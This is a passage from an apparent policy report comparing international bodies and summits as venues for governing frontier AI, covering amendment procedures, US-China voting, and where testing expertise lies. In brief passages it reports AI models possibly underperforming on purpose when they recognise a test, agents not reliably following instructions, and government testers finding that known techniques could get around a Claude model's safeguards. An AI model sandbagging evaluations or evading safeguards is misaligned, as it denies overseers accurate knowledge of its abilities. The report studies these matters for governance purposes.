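
1. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, in which all SOLAS parties can vote for this purpose, adopts the amendment by two-thirds of those present and voting.
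2. The IMO sends it to all parties with a deadline, normally two years away and never less than one.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force for every party except those that objected.

In a treaty with 150 parties, the old rule required 100 governments to accept an amendment, whereas under the new one it takes effect unless 51 object. IMO amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The minimum under MARPOL, the IMO's convention on pollution from ships, is 16 months, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). BIMCO, an association of shipowners, values the fixed date because it lets members know when they must have new equipment on board.

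The IMO has no power to enforce any of this. The state where a ship is registered, its flag state, inspects the ship and issues certificates, and some flag states are much stricter than others. Port states partly make up for this. They normally accept a foreign ship's certificates, but if inspectors have "clear grounds" to think the ship does not match them, they can keep it in port until it is safe to sail. Port states apply the same standards to ships from countries outside the treaty, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one.

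Port authorities can detain or ban shipowners' vessels that fail inspection. The Paris MoU (2026), a group of European and Canadian maritime authorities that share inspection results, reported that 4.18% of inspections in 2025 led to a detention and that its members banned 19 ships from their ports. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* gives the totals as 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions. A country could do the equivalent for AI by refusing to let a model onto its market without a recognised certificate. That could work against a company that sells access through its own servers, but there is no comparable point at which to stop a model whose weights are free to download.

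### Opting out at the WHO

The WHO's constitution lets its members adopt regulations by a simple majority at the World Health Assembly, their annual meeting. Once the WHO has given notice, the regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. Unlike at the IMO, members that object cannot stop a regulation from binding the others, however many object. Article 21 limits this power to five subjects, including the spread of disease and the safety of medicines, so the WHO could not use it to regulate AI in general.

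The main example is the International Health Regulations, which the Assembly adopted in their present form in 2005. A government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and, if it might be an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. After COVID-19 the Assembly agreed amendments by consensus in June 2024. States had ten months from the WHO's formal notice to reject them. The United States did so in July 2025, and the amendments took effect for most other states that September.

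States' duty to report outbreaks is stronger than the WHO's means of checking that they do. States score their own preparedness each year and may invite outside experts to evaluate it. If the WHO learns of an outbreak from the press or from doctors, it can ask the government to confirm, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO cannot inspect a country without its consent or impose penalties. Governments often fear that reporting an outbreak will reduce trade and tourism, and an AI developer would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a breach.

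### Safeguards at the IAEA

The IAEA carries out the most intrusive checks of any body considered here, under agreements with individual states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approves. The state then declares all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, and between visits they rely on seals, cameras and samples. They aim to notice quickly if a "significant quantity" has gone missing. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, about enough for a first bomb.

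Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors at its declared sites did not detect. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that most states have since accepted. It gives inspectors access to more places, including undeclared ones, often at 24 hours' notice.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. This can take years. An opposition group exposed Iran's hidden enrichment plant in August 2002, but the Board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005. It reported the case to the Council in early 2006, and the Council imposed the first UN sanctions that December.

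The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, have no duty to accept inspections, though they have voluntarily offered some civilian sites. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would exempt the two countries where most frontier developers are based. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for compulsory inspection of the leading powers, which the IAEA has never had.

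### Resolutions and treaties in the General Assembly

In the General Assembly, a government circulates a draft resolution and negotiates it informally with others. Most drafts go first to one of six main committees, on which every member state sits. The First Committee handles arms control, for example, and the Second handles development. The full Assembly then decides on the draft, usually by December. A resolution needs a simple majority of those present and voting, or two-thirds on "important questions" such as peace and security, but the Assembly adopts most resolutions without a vote. Resolution 79/239, on military AI, went through the First Committee in 2024 and then passed with only Russia and North Korea voting against it.

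Some drafts go straight to the full Assembly. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and took another 11 months to settle the terms in resolution 79/325. The Assembly often asks the Secretary-General to report on how states have followed its recommendations, but it has no inspectors and states do not have to reply.

To make binding rules, the Assembly can set up a committee or call a conference to negotiate a treaty, and then open the text for signature. Signing alone does not usually bind a state. It must also ratify the treaty, which often requires a vote in its parliament, and the treaty sets how many ratifications bring it into force. Drafters must choose whether to require ratification by particular states, any of which can then block the treaty, or to let it take effect without them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which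 the Assembly adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty is not in force 30 years later. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

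An AI treaty would face the same dilemma. If it needed both the United States and China to enter into force, either could block it indefinitely. If it could enter into force without them, it might regulate no frontier developers.

### Declarations at the summits

An AI summit has no rules of procedure. The host drafts a declaration, sends it to the invited governments, and revises it over some months until enough of them accept it. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the final text can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in February 2025. The host can publish the declaration on the last day of the summit because it needs no ratification.

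Nobody is responsible for following up on what governments agree at the summits, because the summits have no secretariat. Journalists and think tanks have done most of the checking on the commitments companies made there. A summit can still create something lasting if governments agree to fund it outside the summits, as they did with the series of scientific reports that Bengio and colleagues lead.

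### Why AI proposals want tacit acceptance

Any binding limit on frontier AI would depend on technical details, such as a threshold of computing power, a list of dangerous capabilities or a set of tests, and developers would probably outgrow these within a few years. If every update needed fresh ratifications, an AI treaty could end up like the 1960 SOLAS convention, which was in force while its amendments were stuck. So proposals tend to combine a short main treaty on principles with technical annexes that specialists could revise, with the parties' tacit acceptance.

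The time saved is considerable, but modest given how fast AI changes. An amendment that came into force today after the IMO's 24 months would date from December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Drafters could choose a shorter period, and ICAO's procedure may be the better model because its standards can take effect within three months of adoption. But most of ICAO's two years is spent consulting states before adoption, and without that step, many states might opt out of the standards.

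The objection threshold matters even more than the deadline. The IMO's tonnage clause protects the states with the largest registered fleets. If an AI treaty counted computing power the same way, the United States, which has most of it, could block any amendment alone. If the treaty counted only states, the United States could not block an amendment alone but could exempt itself by objecting. Either way, an amendment would apply to American developers only if their government did not object.

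The IMO's recent experience shows how the procedure can fail. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a price on ships' emissions, and planned to bring it into force in late 2027 through tacit acceptance under MARPOL. When they met to adopt it that October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed that it take effect only after explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. That would have left the starting date open, and BIMCO warned that some requirements might apply retroactively. The members never voted on the proposal. Instead they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

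The IMO's environment committee closed on 4 December 2026 without agreement, with a three-page outline and no legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) gives 2029 as the new target for entry into force. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could have made the rules harder to put into practice later.

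BIMCO attributes the dispute to how unusual the amendment was. Updates to MARPOL are usually small and uncontroversial, whereas the framework would have collected very large sums from shipowners. Several governments thought this went beyond the convention's purpose, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could do it if they wished. Tacit acceptance moves quickly when governments think an amendment maintains an agreement they have already made, but they are likely to contest one that looks like a new agreement. Changes to an AI threshold could easily be contested for this reason. Most parties might see lowering the threshold as routine, while the country whose companies it newly covered might see it as a new restriction on its most important industry.

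There is no AI treaty yet in which to use the procedure. Silence counts as consent only for states that have already ratified a treaty saying so. Some existing treaties have such a procedure, but it covers only their own subjects, and governments that objected to a carbon price in MARPOL would surely object to frontier AI rules in a treaty on health or radio.

Founding treaties take years to enter into force. The Chicago Convention took 28 months from signature, even though it needed only 26 ratifications and governments were eager to resume international air travel after a world war. The 1974 SOLAS convention took five and a half years. The UN Secretary-General has asked for a multilateral framework on AI by November 2027. If the framework were a treaty signed that month and ratified as fast as the Chicago Convention, it would enter into force in March 2030, and the first tacit amendment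 would come later.

| Rule | Legal force | Usual duration | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU Recommendation, fast route | Voluntary | From 10 weeks after consent | None |
| ITU Recommendation, slow route | Voluntary | At least 3 months from announcement | None |
| Radio Regulations | Binding | Revision every 3–4 years | Frequency register, disputes board |
| ICAO standard | Binding unless a state files a difference | About 2 years from proposal | Audits of governments |
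| IMO technical amendment | Binding on parties that do not object | 16–24 months from adoption | Flag-state certificates, port inspections |
| WHO regulations | Binding unless a state opts out | About 12–16 months from adoption | States' own reports |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Binding on the state that concludes it | 18 months on paper, often longer | Inspections, referral to the Security Council |
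| General Assembly resolution | Recommendation | Weeks to about a year | Reports at most |
| Treaty opened by the Assembly | Binding on states that ratify | Several years | Whatever the treaty provides |
| Summit declaration | Political promise | Several months | None |

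## Which countries take part, and on what terms

Practically every state has a seat in the ITU and the General Assembly. The ITU's 194 members are the UN's 193 plus the Vatican. Each member has one vote in both bodies, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same voting power as India. At the AI summits, the G7 and the G20, a host or a fixed group of members decides who attends.

### Universal membership and invitation lists

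The ITU and the General Assembly have near-universal membership but exclude Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because China regards the island as its own territory. An invitation-only group can involve Taiwan. The United States launched one, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

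The Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, so attendance depends partly on US visas. A 1947 agreement with the UN obliges the United States to let delegates in, but US visa restrictions kept the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, away from New York for a second year in a row, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Zambia has also raised the problem that nobody has secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 Dialogue.

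G7 and G20 hosts have considerable freedom over whom they invite. For the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, though it did not have to invite any non-members. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, announced late in 2025 that it would not invite South Africa, a founding member.

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. In 2024 it looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 of the 193 UN members, most of them developing countries, had taken part in none. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills 2026) describes China as exploiting this gap. The figure is now out of date, because many more countries signed the New Delhi declaration than any earlier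 summit text. But a country has less say when it signs a host's draft than when it can amend the text and vote on it. This could affect frontier safety, since a government that had no say in a rule has less reason to enforce it when a company offers a cheaper model that breaks it.

The states that host frontier developers have reasons to prefer a small group. In one, they can trade concessions across subjects and discuss a model's weaknesses without telling 190 other governments how to exploit them. In the General Assembly, each has one vote and can be heavily outvoted, which leaves it only the leverage of withholding money, data or compliance. But a small group has less influence over a rival that stays outside. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration in a session without China. China attended the ministers' meeting the next day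 but did not sign the ministers' statement.

Countries that mainly use frontier AI have an equal vote at the UN, and their priorities differ from those of the people most worried about frontier risk. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN vote cannot give these countries access to a model, but the American government can. Many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access after the American government held up Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026.

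These countries can work with more than one camp. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed up to China's new AI organisation three weeks later. El Salvador also joined Pax Silica that June, shortly before co-chairing the UN's Global Dialogue.

### How the United States and China have voted and signed

| Date | Venue | Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Declaration | Signed | Signed |
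| March 2024 | General Assembly | First AI resolution, by consensus | Proposed it | Supported it |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Ministers' statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| July 2024 | General Assembly | Resolution on capacity-building, by consensus | Supported it | Proposed it |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| August 2025 | General Assembly | Creation of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | Supported it |
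| February 2026 | General Assembly | Appointment of the Panel, 117–2 | Against | In favour |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Declaration | Signed | Signed |

Until 2025 the United States conducted much of its AI diplomacy through the UN, where it and China supported each other's resolutions on AI. The Trump administration changed course within weeks of taking office. At the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's statement. According to Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, 58 countries supported it, including China, France and India. Nawar writes that both governments declined because the statement lacked "operational clarity" and paid too little attention to national security, but those were mainly the United Kingdom's stated reasons, while the United States objected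 to regulation.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. So the administration can see a use for the UN in this field, at least where other countries' weapons are concerned.

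The clearest test came in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the Scientific Panel's 40 members. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

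Despite the defeat, the Panel has two American members, the most that the resolution creating it allows for any nationality. China also has two. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, without a vote, to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that oversees the UN system.

Later that month the United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration. Nawar counts 86 countries. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), published three weeks after the summit, reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations. The larger figure includes bodies such as the EU, and India probably collected some late endorsements, so "about 90 signatories" is safe. Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI".

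The United States seems to object to any standing international body with a say on AI, even an advisory one, and a summit declaration creates no such body. Nawar and Brookings both explain the American position differently, saying that Washington accepts voluntary cooperation and refuses binding rules. That explains New Delhi, but not the vote on the Panel, which cannot bind anybody and whose first report contained no policy recommendations. It doesn't explain Doha either, where the United States proposed to keep the ITU out of AI governance although ITU standards are voluntary.

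The United States still takes part in the UN's AI work. It sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue in July 2026, which counts as working-level attendance. It was much less isolated in November, when the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The American, British and EU delegations all criticised the draft.

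The increase from two opponents in February to 57 probably doesn't mean that the American view is spreading. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft would influence a separate review of UN digital policy before talks on that review had begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes does not report how China voted. The committee's approval is only a first step.

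### Which UN bodies the United States has left

The United States withdrew from the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice, and leaves UNESCO on 31 December 2026. In 2025 it stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council, stopped funding the UN agency for reproductive health, and paid none of its share of the UN's regular budget. It also kept the Biden administration's January 2024 halt on funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. A White House memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system, including the UN climate convention, UN Women, the UN University and UNCTAD.

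The ITU, ICAO, the IMO and the IAEA are not on that list, and the United States took its proposals on AI to the ITU's conference in Doha ten months later. Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that delegates there re-elected Bogdan-Martin, an American, with 164 of the 173 votes cast. Her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese. She does not represent Washington, but her position gives the United States another reason to stay in the ITU, whose work on radio frequencies and satellites it already needs.

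The departures take the United States out of UNESCO, which has the broadest recommendation on AI ethics, and UNCTAD, which called for mandatory AI incident reporting in 2026. The United States remains in the General Assembly, where it can vote against the Panel but cannot abolish it alone.

### China's preference for the UN, and its own organisation

China has taken the opposite position on venue since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative supported setting up an international AI institution within the UN framework. A further document from October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", calls for rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to Mills. The UN suits China partly because it often acts there with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. A Uruguayan diplomat spoke for both in regretting the American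 call for a vote on the Panel, and China then asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China also risks little at the UN, because the Assembly cannot bind it and it has a veto in the Security Council.

Yet China's own new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and it had no announced members for a year, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation that upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

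Another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 had signed. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first signatory to ratify and that the organisation was not yet fully operational.

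Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed dialogue in July at which experts thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. The experts also remarked that no Western and few African countries had joined. The point about Africa looks wrong, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the first 29 signatories. Their view of the commitments is better supported. The agreement's stated aims are broad, and Chinese officials talk mostly about practical partnerships and training for developing countries. Under those plans, WAICO would compete with the ITU for capacity-building projects and would not limit what any developer can build.

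### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. The Biden administration held one official meeting on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, calls it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in 2026, they agreed to resume official talks on AI. They expected to meet again in Washington in September, and Hass took the publicity around the announcement to mean that both wanted some progress by then. He thought the most likely subject was attacks on critical infrastructure. His colleague David Edelman added the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but doubted that the leaders could discuss something so sensitive.

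Edelman and Hass take part in a seven-year-old unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, so they have an interest in arguing that such talks matter. Their main argument is about speed. Edelman says that if national governments cannot keep up with AI, international organisations may have even more trouble, and that the two countries with the most to lose should talk first. Bilateral talks also avoid the question of venue, which the two powers might otherwise dispute for months. But other governments have no seat in these talks and may never learn what the two agreed.

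### Whether a venue needs both powers, and whether it can include everyone

A group of countries that controls a large market or a scarce component can impose some constraints on frontier AI without including both the United States and China. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developers are based, and neither the United States nor China had to agree to it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have also restricted China's supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them, without China's agreement.

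These measures have gaps. A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024, and a condition on sales does much less to constrain a model that a company uses only internally. Chip controls slow a country down but don't make its models safer. Limiting how companies train or use their most capable systems requires the cooperation of the government with authority over them. Neither power is likely to accept such a limit alone while the other's companies carry on. In the Assembly, the American delegate described AI as a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. The common view that both powers must take part therefore looks right for limits of this kind, but their participation isn't enough, since both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi and neither accepted a limit.

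Venues that include every country can agree on specifics, though critics of the UN say they cannot. The ITU's Radio Regulations allocate individual bands of spectrum. Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which sets dates for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Even on AI, the Assembly settled the Panel's size, its members' three-year terms and the cap on each nationality.

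Universal venues have been vague about frontier safety, and some experts at the July dialogue in Geneva found the discussion abstract. Smaller venues have hardly done better. G7 ministers updated a reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but their leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention it. The number of members in a venue matters less than what those members want. Most governments at the UN would rather have help with AI than rules for it, so discussion in universal venues tends to move from frontier safety to assistance.

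The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with 24 countries and the European Community, including the largest producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the rest of the world joined later. AI could follow a similar order. The experts at the July dialogue doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download. An agreement between them on one such problem would give the other 191 members something specific to join.

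## Where the technical knowledge, staff and money are

An agreement between Washington and Beijing about a dangerous model would work only if someone could establish that the model was dangerous. Testers prefer to get a model before its release. They also prefer to have its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still be able to explain how to make it. They set it tasks such as breaking into a mock company network, and they spend days or weeks improving its prompts and tools, since a poor setup makes a model look safer than it is. Then they compare its results with those of skilled people. This takes access to the model, specialists in fields like virology and hacking, a good deal of computing power, and premises secure enough to hold the results. Hardly any public bodies have these resources apart from a few national institutes.

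### The ITU's standards, staff and budget

In a March 2026 report to its Council, the ITU listed its 470 or more AI standards and related publications by study group but gave no count for most subjects. The multimedia group has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, probably about a third of the total.

| Subject | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | AI tools for running 5G and later networks, signalling, load balancing | Not given |
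| Media | JPEG AI image compression, speech quality, AI in broadcasting | Most of the multimedia group's 150 or more |
| AI agents | Security threats, trust frameworks, identity, communication between agents | Not given, many still in draft |
| Robots | A new standard on "embodied" AI and a focus group | One standard |
| Environment and cities | Measuring AI's environmental impact, smart cities | Not given |
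| Dangerous capabilities or loss of control | None listed | None |

The work on AI agents comes closest to frontier safety. An identity standard could help trace an agent after a break-in, but it wouldn't help determine beforehand whether a model was capable of one. The ITU is also developing a benchmark for generative AI, but only for telecommunications. General standards for managing AI risk come mostly from the joint committee of ISO and IEC. These set out how a company should organise its risk management but don't include tests of what its models can do.

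A review of the ITU's AI activities in 2025 counted over 40 staff as "active AI curators", meaning people who help put together the programme of the AI for Good conference. That work takes different skills from testing a model. The ITU also runs a "sandbox" that gives researchers computing power, datasets and models, but its purpose is to help them build applications that fit ITU standards.

The ITU relies on outside engineers to write its standards, so its lack of in-house testers is normal. It could gain frontier AI expertise fairly quickly if developers and national institutes sent people, but they currently have little reason to.

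The ITU has almost no room in its budget to hire its own experts. It planned to spend CHF 164.3 million in 2025 and finished the year with a surplus. In ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), the Secretary-General asked the Council for CHF 1 million of the surplus for AI, to cover both AI for Good and tasks set by the 2024 standards assembly. The Council approved the money in May, but the ITU's resolution of the same title allots all of it to AI for Good, for 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027. If the money covers only those 18 people, it comes to about CHF 55,000 each.

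The Council also gave CHF 2.3 million from the same surplus to the processing of satellite filings, which had slowed to about 14 months against a goal of four. The two allocations suggest how the ITU ranks AI among its tasks.

The Council had also built a CHF 6 million cut into the budget for 2026 and 2027. By May the ITU had saved half of that by reducing staff travel and consultants' contracts, according to its *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026), and some Council members wanted it to reduce those contracts further. The ITU is therefore spending less on consultants while relying on them for AI for Good, and it will lose most of what they learn when they leave.

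Members look unlikely to contribute more money. Each government chooses how many "contributory units" to pay, and before Doha a unit cost CHF 318,000 a year. The Council of the EU wanted zero nominal growth in that price, which would mean less real money each year as costs rise. The Doha priorities that Gibson relayed do not include new funds for AI. Donors fill some of the gap. Google's charitable arm supports AI training for teachers, and Japan has paid for workshops in Asia. Donors generally choose projects with visible beneficiaries, and raising money for a laboratory to test dangerous models would be much harder.

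### What the Scientific Panel knows and how

The UN's Scientific Panel has much more expertise in AI itself than the ITU's staff. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society and government. In March 2026 they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Other members include Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to its *FAQ*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has less freedom, since governments approve the summary of each of its reports line by line.

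The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research. For its first report, it held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online, all within about three months. The members broadly agreed on the text, but none had to endorse every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Many older tests no longer separate a good model from a better one, and models may have memorised the answers to others. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. The Panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

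The Panel's findings about who does the testing matter more for the choice of venue. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own thresholds for withholding them. The Panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

The Panel is no better placed than those governments, because the General Assembly gave it no right to see models, developers' test results or incident logs. If a company released a worrying model, the Panel could explain what the published evidence showed and what was missing, but it could examine the model only if the company allowed it. Its mandate also excludes military AI, which the Panel interprets as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. It did look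 at private groups and found that AI is lowering the expertise they would need for a biological weapon, but it said the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) doubt the Panel's independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They point out that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, then relies on benchmark scores and forecasts that come largely from developers or people close to them. They also object that the UN names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without the amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the UN does not publish the declarations. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect opposition to the Panel itself.

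The complaint about evidence is fair but hard to act on. Without its own access, the Panel can either use what developers publish or leave out much of what is known about the newest models. It could at least mark findings that rest only on a developer's claims. Publishing the declarations and the donors' terms would take few resources.

The Panel can react fairly fast to events, as its brief on the summer's break-in at OpenAI and Hugging Face showed. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the models it describes will probably be out of date by then. Any annual report on AI has this problem, but it is more serious for a body that people might expect to warn them about a particular model.

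### Agency staff in an Assembly process

The UN's digital office in New York leads the secretariat that the Panel shares with the Global Dialogue. The Panel's report names 21 people, of whom nine are rapporteurs, three from UNESCO, two from the ITU and four from other parts of the UN. Three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration, an arrangement meant to keep officials away from the science. The ITU and UNESCO also coordinate the Dialogue and lead a working group on AI that covers more than 60 UN bodies.

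The ITU's members have never given it a mandate to work on frontier safety, but under this arrangement its staff can help with a report on deceptive models because the General Assembly asked for one. The arrangement costs little and needs no new treaty. It adds less technical knowledge than the list of participating organisations suggests, because rapporteurs and organisers support the scientists but do no testing. The ITU also has to find the staff time while its budget is shrinking.

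Tucker and colleagues want the Panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, because the digital office has its own policy aims. The rule about the editors partly achieves this, but the same office still coordinates the secretariat, handles fundraising and runs communications.

### The summits' report and the safety institutes

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report two years before the UN had a panel. Bengio and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote its 2026 edition, the International AI Safety Report, had full discretion over the content. Government-nominated advisers comment on the text and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites the report as evidence.

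The two overlap a good deal, so a government could reasonably ask why it needs both. The UN Panel's main advantage is that it answers to every country, including the many that had no part in the Bletchley process. The older report is closer to testing because its secretariat is at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models, while the Panel's secretariat works among diplomats.

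The UK institute is probably the strongest public body in this field. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, more than a third of the ITU's regular budget. The United States has a smaller counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

The two have tested models together before release, and in December 2024 they published results for OpenAI's o1. American testers gave it 40 hacking challenges, of which it solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. A month earlier, the two had tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and found that known techniques could usually get around its safeguards. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the tests showed that two governments could, with the companies' agreement, examine the same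 unreleased model and publish what they found.

Ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China was not a founding member, and its research institutions set up their own counterpart in 2025.

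The network has published the results of three joint exercises. The first, in late 2024, was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, made-up answers and languages. In the second, members led by Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two freely downloadable models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automated graders did not always agree with human reviewers. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the cybersecurity tests. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

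These exercises are useful groundwork for common tests, but they relied heavily on models that anyone can download, which avoids the question of access. They also did not cover biological weapons, and tests for those contain information that governments are reluctant to share even with allies. The American institute is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises, so the country with most of the frontier developers was missing from much of the joint work.

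The UN Panel lists the network alongside the summits and the standards bodies and calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The description fits the network because no treaty requires it to continue, and a new UK government could shrink its strongest member in a single budget.

### How ICAO and the IAEA came by their experts

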